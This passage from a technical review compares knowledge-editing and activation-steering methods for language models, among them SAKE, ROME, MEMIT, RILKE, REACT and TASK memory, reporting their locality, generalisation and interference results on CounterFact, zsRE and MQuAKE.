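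SAKE's locality depends entirely on its gate. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are the same kind of question about another subject, so their embeddings can lie close to the edited prompt's. Widening the gate raised generalisation but lowered locality, the same trade-off that limits gated stores such as GRACE.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) repeated the comparison on 120 CounterFact edits. ROME again had better locality than SAKE in Llama-2 (91% vs. 84%), but SAKE's lead in generalisation shrank from 14 points to 2. In a study of single edits, MEMIT matched or beat SAKE on all three measures in Llama-2, with 100% success, 83% generalisation and 94% locality. SAKE's advantage over weight edits therefore seems to depend on which rewordings are tested and how many edits the model holds at once.

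Cao and colleagues also examined where weight edits take effect. They compared each layer's contribution to the new answer before and after editing, and found that attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the increase. This agrees with the surge in attention that Holmov and colleagues measured. Cao and colleagues then built a steering method, MEGA, that applies SAKE-like maps across those layers instead of only at the last one. On CounterFact, it raised generalisation to 93% in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Llama-2, and locality to 87% and 89%. The reported results use the range of layers that worked best for each model and test set, which favours MEGA somewhat.

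### Consequences and contradiction

The two studies disagree on well-known subjects from RippleEdits, the test set that pairs edits with their consequences. *SAKE* reports that its method beat ROME on every measure in both models. In Llama-2, it correctly answered 44% of one kind of two-step question, compared with 28% for ROME. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, SAKE got 13% of these questions right and ROME 20%. SAKE also gave the new answer to the edited question itself in just 45% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 47% in Llama-2, while ROME did so in at least 96%.

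The prompts used to compute the map may be one reason. For this test, SAKE's developers included consequences of each edit as well as rewordings, so the steering was based partly on answers that should follow from the edit. Cao and colleagues mention generating only rewordings. When SAKE's developers gave MEMIT ten consequences as extra edits, it still did worse than ROME on most measures, perhaps because edits with the same subject compete for one key.

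*SAKE* also tests whether an edit survives a prompt that casts doubt on it. After a prompt stating that the new answer was wrong, Llama-2 still gave the new answer in 92% of cases with SAKE and 1% with ROME. With a second prompt, which explicitly suggested the old answer, the figures were 99% and 23%. SAKE replaces the vector from which the model predicts the answer after the model has processed the doubts, so we would expect them to have little effect. Whether this is an advantage depends on the edit, because someone who pointed out a real mistake in an edited fact would have just as little effect.

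### Facts stored as fixed shifts

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested whether steering could carry facts from one conversation to the next. For example, a user might say "My dog's name is Pepper" and then make three ordinary remarks. Jumle ran the model on the remarks with and without the sentence about the dog, and averaged the difference in the residual stream over the remarks' tokens. In a later conversation, Jumle added this average difference to the residual stream at three late layers whenever the topic matched. The test covered 12 facts and two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B.

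The model had to use the fact in tasks that did not ask for it directly, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister by name. Qwen3.5-9B also served as the judge of whether each reply was coherent and used the fact correctly. Two judges from other model families led to the same conclusion, and Jumle excluded a third because it marked replies as using names that did not appear in them. At most 15% of the smaller model's replies and 12% of the larger model's passed, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Stronger steering made the model mention the fact more often, but mostly by repeating it in loops. When asked for the dog's name, for example, it wrote "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Steering also never improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the facts. The models did no better than chance on these questions without help and scored 94% with the fact in the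 prompt.

The gate did not cause the problem. About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those of the unsteered model, compared with only 6% to 10% when the gate was forced open.

Jumle's explanation is that attention recomputes what a fact in the prompt implies for each question, whereas a stored shift is a fixed average. Averaging removes anything that depends on the question and leaves only the word itself. When Jumle converted the stored shifts into scores for the vocabulary, the right word reached the top ten only in the last sixth of the network. Halfway through the network, its median rank was about 70,000.

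In a follow-up experiment, Jumle tested where models read a fact stated in the prompt by replacing internal vectors with those from a prompt that gave the dog another name. Replacing the vector where the name appeared switched the answer completely, while replacing the one at "dog" in the question had no effect. The model's attention retrieves the name from the place where the user stated it, and adding a vector elsewhere does not create such a place. This part of the study used smaller models and seven facts, so its results support the explanation but don't prove it.

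### Why the results differ

SAKE was tested on CounterFact prompts, which stop just before the answer, so the model only has to produce the right next word. Jumle's memory was tested on whole replies, in which the model had to put the name in the right place and not keep repeating it. His shifts did point to the right word in the last layers, so they might have done much better on a completion test. Nobody has run SAKE on Jumle's prompts.

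SAKE and Jumle also intervene differently. SAKE learns from prompts that end where the answer belongs, and changes one vector before generation continues. Jumle's shift comes from remarks that don't necessarily call for the fact, and it acts on every token while the gate is open, which makes loops likely. SAKE's map also depends on the input. Steering with one fixed vector works poorly when prompts are reworded. In SAKE's own comparison, a fixed vector produced the new answer to most edited prompts but to only 35% to 41% of the rewordings.

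Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, provide evidence that learned, input-dependent steering can do more than supply the next word. Their method, RILKE, trains a small module for each fact that changes a middle-layer vector h to

h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions. The module replaces the part of h along those directions with Ah + b and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adds random noise to h so that the module also works for reworded questions, whose vectors lie nearby. For each new question, RILKE finds the most similar stored question and uses that question's module if the cosine similarity is above 0.9.

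In the main test, each fact was a long, free-form answer. After 1,000 edits with RILKE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reproduced the answers to the original questions almost exactly. On reworded questions, its answers scored 0.96 for similarity to the right ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.03 under MEMIT. The model's accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 63% to 19% under MEMIT, but only to 62% under RILKE. Most of that preserved accuracy is probably due to RILKE's gate staying closed, because over 98% of irrelevant questions triggered no module.

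RILKE keeps facts out of the model's weights, but they can still overwrite one another when they share a module. In groups of about 13 similar facts, training on all of them together gave a score of 1.00 on the original questions, but adding them one at a time gave 0.74. RILKE avoids this interference mainly by giving each fact its own module.

REACT lies between a fixed vector and a learned map. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, train one direction r per layer for each fact and, when a classifier opens the gate, change the vector to

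h + α sign(h · r) r

REACT was designed for edits that spread too far. For example, after an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Dončić to the Lakers, a model may answer "Lakers" when asked for his teammates. In the reported results, REACT reduced such errors on almost every measure while keeping success, generalisation and locality in balance. But the sign in the formula can reverse the push from one input to another, so REACT does not test whether a truly fixed vector can hold a fact.

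### Combining text, an edit and steering

TASK memory divides the work between three components. Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TASK Memory*, start from AI agents that keep facts as written notes and add the relevant ones to the prompt. A model may ignore such a note and give the old answer from its weights. It may also apply the note to the wrong subject, so that a note about the Eiffel Tower changes its answer about the Louvre. For each fact, TASK memory stores:

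- a text note, which contains the fact
- a removable weight edit like ROME's, which the system adds to one MLP matrix and can later subtract exactly
- a pair of steering vectors, v⁺ to make the model follow the note and v⁻ to make it answer as if the note were absent

A shared gate decides when to use them. For each token t of a question, it computes the response of the edit's key kₑ to the token's key kₜ and takes the largest:

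r = max over t of (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₜ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The response r is the interference coefficient p, used here as a detector. The gate opens if r reaches a threshold halfway between the lowest response to prompts about the fact and the highest response to similar prompts about other subjects. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. A permanent ROME edit would pass 30% of its value shift to a fact with a p of 0.3. With the gate, the system does not load the edit for a question about that fact, because 0.3 is below the threshold.

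Zhao and colleagues train the vectors for each fact while the weights stay fixed. They adjust v⁺ to make the new answer likely when the prompt contains both the note and a question about the note's subject. They adjust v⁻ on prompts that combine the note with questions about other subjects, so that the model's predictions match those it makes without the note. The vectors act only on the last token of the prompt and on the tokens the model generates. Preparing one fact on one GPU takes about 4 seconds for the edit and 25 seconds for the steering vectors.

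In the first test, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 300 CounterFact facts, one at a time. When a method included a note, they put the note in the prompt for every question, even those about neighbouring subjects. "Wrong use" is the share of neighbouring questions that the model answered with the edited fact's new answer. The composite is the harmonic mean of success, generalisation and locality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other figures are percentages.

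| Components | Success | Generalisation | Locality | Wrong use | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 0.015 |
| Edit | 95.3 | 79.7 | 94.8 | 2.8 | 0.893 |
| Text | 91.7 | 88.2 | 67.8 | 39.2 | 0.811 |
| Text and edit | 99.0 | 96.8 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 0.745 |
| Text, edit and steering | 99.7 | 97.3 | 70.0 | 16.3 | 0.867 |
| Text and steering | 99.3 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 7.5 | 0.919 |
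| Steering | 0.7 | 1.7 | 83.9 | 1.5 | 0.014 |

The edit alone did far less harm to neighbours than the note. The comparison makes the note look worse than it would in practice, though, because a sensible system would not show the note for questions about other subjects.

Adding the edit to the note made results worse for neighbours, although the edit alone was almost harmless. This looks like the "loud facts" problem that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found, since the note names the edited subject and so triggers the edit. Wrong use also rose in three of the four other models Zhao and colleagues tested, but fell in Gemma-3-27B.

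For single facts, steering removed most of the wrong use, which the edit had helped to cause. Text with steering but no edit had the best composite score. Adding the edit lowered that score in four models and made almost no difference in Gemma.

Of the neighbouring questions that the unedited model got right, 32% went wrong with text alone and 18% with text and steering. Errors in which the model gave the edited fact's answer fell from 24% to 5% of these questions, but other errors rose from about 8% to 13%. Steering alone also lowered locality to 84%, so the vectors probably caused some of these other errors.

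The low success of steering alone (0.7%) is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues trained v⁺ with the answer already in the prompt, so v⁺ did not have to store it. v⁺ learned mostly general information. When they replaced each fact's vectors with the average over all 300 facts, but kept the separate gates, the composite fell only from 0.919 to 0.909.

The benefit of steering also varied with the model. On CounterFact, it raised the composite for text by 43 points in Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers often did not reflect its notes, and by 2 points in Qwen3-14B, whose answers usually did. On zsRE, it helped in four models but lowered the composite by 5 points in Gemma, a loss just short of statistical significance.

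### Always-on edits and gated edits

A deployed agent has to hold many facts at once. Zhao and colleagues stored all 300 CounterFact facts for Qwen3-8B and retrieved two notes per question with BM25, a standard keyword search. They compared this with showing only the notes that passed the gate. The edits were either one joint patch, active for every question, or separate patches that the gate loaded when needed.

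| Notes shown | Edits | Steering | Generalisation | Locality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retrieved | none | no | 83.3 | 64.9 | 0.782 |
| All retrieved | joint, always on | no | 93.2 | 51.3 | 0.736 |
| Gated | none | no | 82.2 | 96.9 | 0.898 |
| Gated | separate, gated | no | 89.7 | 94.7 | 0.942 |
| Gated | none | yes | 89.3 | 96.9 | 0.950 |
| Gated | separate, gated | yes | 90.0 | 95.2 | 0.946 |

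The always-on patch reduced locality by 14 points, compared with 2 for the gated patches. Gating may not explain the whole difference, because the always-on patch also combined all the edits in one solution and worked alongside irrelevant notes that could trigger it. The gate's largest improvement to locality came from hiding notes, before it loaded any edit. On zsRE, the always-on patch did not reduce locality.

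With 3,000 stored facts, gated text and steering still had a composite score of 0.926, and adding gated edits gave 0.916. Gated edits therefore avoid much of the damage that permanent edits accumulate, because each question loads only a few of them. In this test, however, they did not improve on text and steering alone.

The gate works less well when questions do not name the subject. On 128 questions about past conversations, the model answered 39 correctly when shown only the notes that passed the gate, compared with 96 when ordinary keyword search chose the notes. Zhao and colleagues switched to a gate based on overall meaning for such questions and left the edits out. On another set of conversations, the model answered 34% of questions correctly using text and steering with that gate, compared with 60% when it had the full conversation in its prompt.

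Facts about the same subject are also difficult because they share a key. In a collection of 323 facts about 154 subjects, about 10% of answers confused one fact with another about the same subject, whichever components were in use. A joint patch for all these facts reached only 1.5% accuracy in Qwen3-8B. Separate patches raised accuracy by 7 points over gated text alone, so they can help even though the gate does not distinguish between the facts.

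### When two versions share one patch

Revising a fact creates two edits with nearly the same key but different values. In a trial on development data, Zhao and colleagues stored 100 facts, revised 50 of them and put every version into one joint patch. The model then gave the current answer in 1.3% of cases, and locality fell to zero.

The algebra suggests why. Take two whitened keys of length 1 with a cosine of c, and write their value shifts as s + d and s − d, so that s is what the two have in common and d is half their difference. Without any penalty on the size of the update, a patch that satisfies both edits changes the value for another key by

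s (a + b)/(1 + c) + d (a − b)/(1 − c)

where a and b are that key's overlaps with the two edited keys. If c is 0.99, the difference d is divided by 0.01. A fact with overlaps of only 0.12 and 0.10 then receives twice d, although a single edit would have passed on about a tenth of its shift. The patch has to produce very different outputs for almost identical inputs, and the large weights this requires disturb other facts. A penalty on the update's size, which Zhao and colleagues do use, reduces the effect but also makes the edits less exact.

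With separate patches and only the latest version active, the model gave the current answer in 99% of cases, and locality was 95%. The gate alone would not have achieved this, because it opens for both versions of a fact. In a harder test with both versions active, gated text, edits and steering together gave the current answer for only 42% of revised facts in Qwen3-8B and 38% in Llama-3.1-8B. When the system automatically withdrew the old version's note, edit and vectors, these figures rose to 89% and 95%.

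Steering can make such conflicts worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding steering to gated text lowered accuracy on revised facts from 70% to 41% while both versions were active, because both v⁺ vectors were triggered and each pushed the model toward its own answer. Steering vectors are easy to remove, but the system still has to detect that they are out of date.

### Where the edit helps

Zhao and colleagues found that the edit clearly helped on MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine an edited fact with other knowledge. One question might ask for the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on 600 questions, in percent.

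| Components | Right answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 27.5 |
| Edit | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Text | 69.0 | 6.5 |
| Text and both steering vectors | 62.2 | 9.2 |
| Text and v⁺ | 69.3 | 6.3 |
| Text and edit | 76.8 | 3.2 |
| Text, edit and v⁺ | 76.5 | 3.0 |

By itself, the edit halved the number of old answers but rarely led to the right one. This fits the earlier evidence that editing a fact seldom changes the model's answers about what follows from it. With the note in the prompt, the same edit added about 8 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weight change helps the model chain facts together. The edit may instead make the model put more emphasis on the note. This extra emphasis misleads the model about neighbours, but it would be useful when every note in the prompt is relevant. Repeating or highlighting the note in the prompt, without an edit, would help distinguish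 the two explanations.

On questions about several linked facts, using both steering vectors lowered accuracy because such questions don't name every subject. The gate stays closed for subjects that aren't named, so v⁻ suppresses notes that the model needs. Zhao and colleagues therefore use only v⁺ for these questions. The full combination also beat text by 34 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Phi-4, but by only 1 in Qwen3-14B. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the edit from that of steering.

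### Training steering to correct an edit

Zhao and colleagues originally hoped that steering could learn to compensate for an edit's errors. They trained a second set of vectors on the edited model and compared it with the set trained on the original model. The new vectors adapted to the edit, since they worked less well once the edit was removed. In the CounterFact test with text, edit and steering, they cut wrong use on neighbours from 16.3% to 10.3%.

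But the composite rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance, and on zsRE it fell by 0.9. Across thirteen comparisons in several models and settings, training on the edited model helped significantly in two and hurt significantly in three. The largest loss, 5 points, came with the always-on joint patch, which probably needed the most correction. Each pair of vectors had been trained to correct a single edit, so it may not have been able to correct 300 at once.

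These experiments all kept the note in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test that combines an edit with steering but omits the note, which would show whether steering can repair the side effects of an ordinary weight edit. They also do not report results on general abilities, such as exam performance, or combine steering with a long sequence of permanent edits.

### Steering for behaviour

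Steering has a better record with habits and skills than with facts. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from an agent's past successes and failures, then retrieved the vectors from similar tasks when the agent faced a new one. Qwen3-8B's average score on four sets of agent tasks rose from 30.6 to 36.3. Written step-by-step procedures raised it to 37.9, and the two together raised it to 41.9. A standard steering method that used one fixed vector for all tasks lowered the score to 22.8, so even for skills the vector has to depend on the situation.

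Broad preferences fall somewhere in between. In Jumle's study, stored shifts for preferences such as being vegetarian moved replies slightly in the right direction at moderate strength, though the result failed his preregistered test. Dislikes could even reverse. For "I can't stand jazz music", a shift computed by subtracting the average for similar statements about other kinds of music made the model recommend jazz, so a stored vector can evidently keep a topic but lose the user's attitude to it. Subtracting the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", preserved the dislike.

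Chavira Juárez, Gonzalez Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled knowledge updating in memory-enabled AI agents*, propose choosing a method based on how widely and how long a change should apply. They would put temporary information in the prompt, store personal facts in an external memory, use steering for behaviour, and edit weights only for stable corrections that apply everywhere and have passed strict tests. They report no experiments testing this proposal. The TASK memory results support using text for facts and steering for behaviour, but the edits were removable and the facts were invented, so the results cannot show whether a permanent edit is worth its side effects, even for a stable, true correction.
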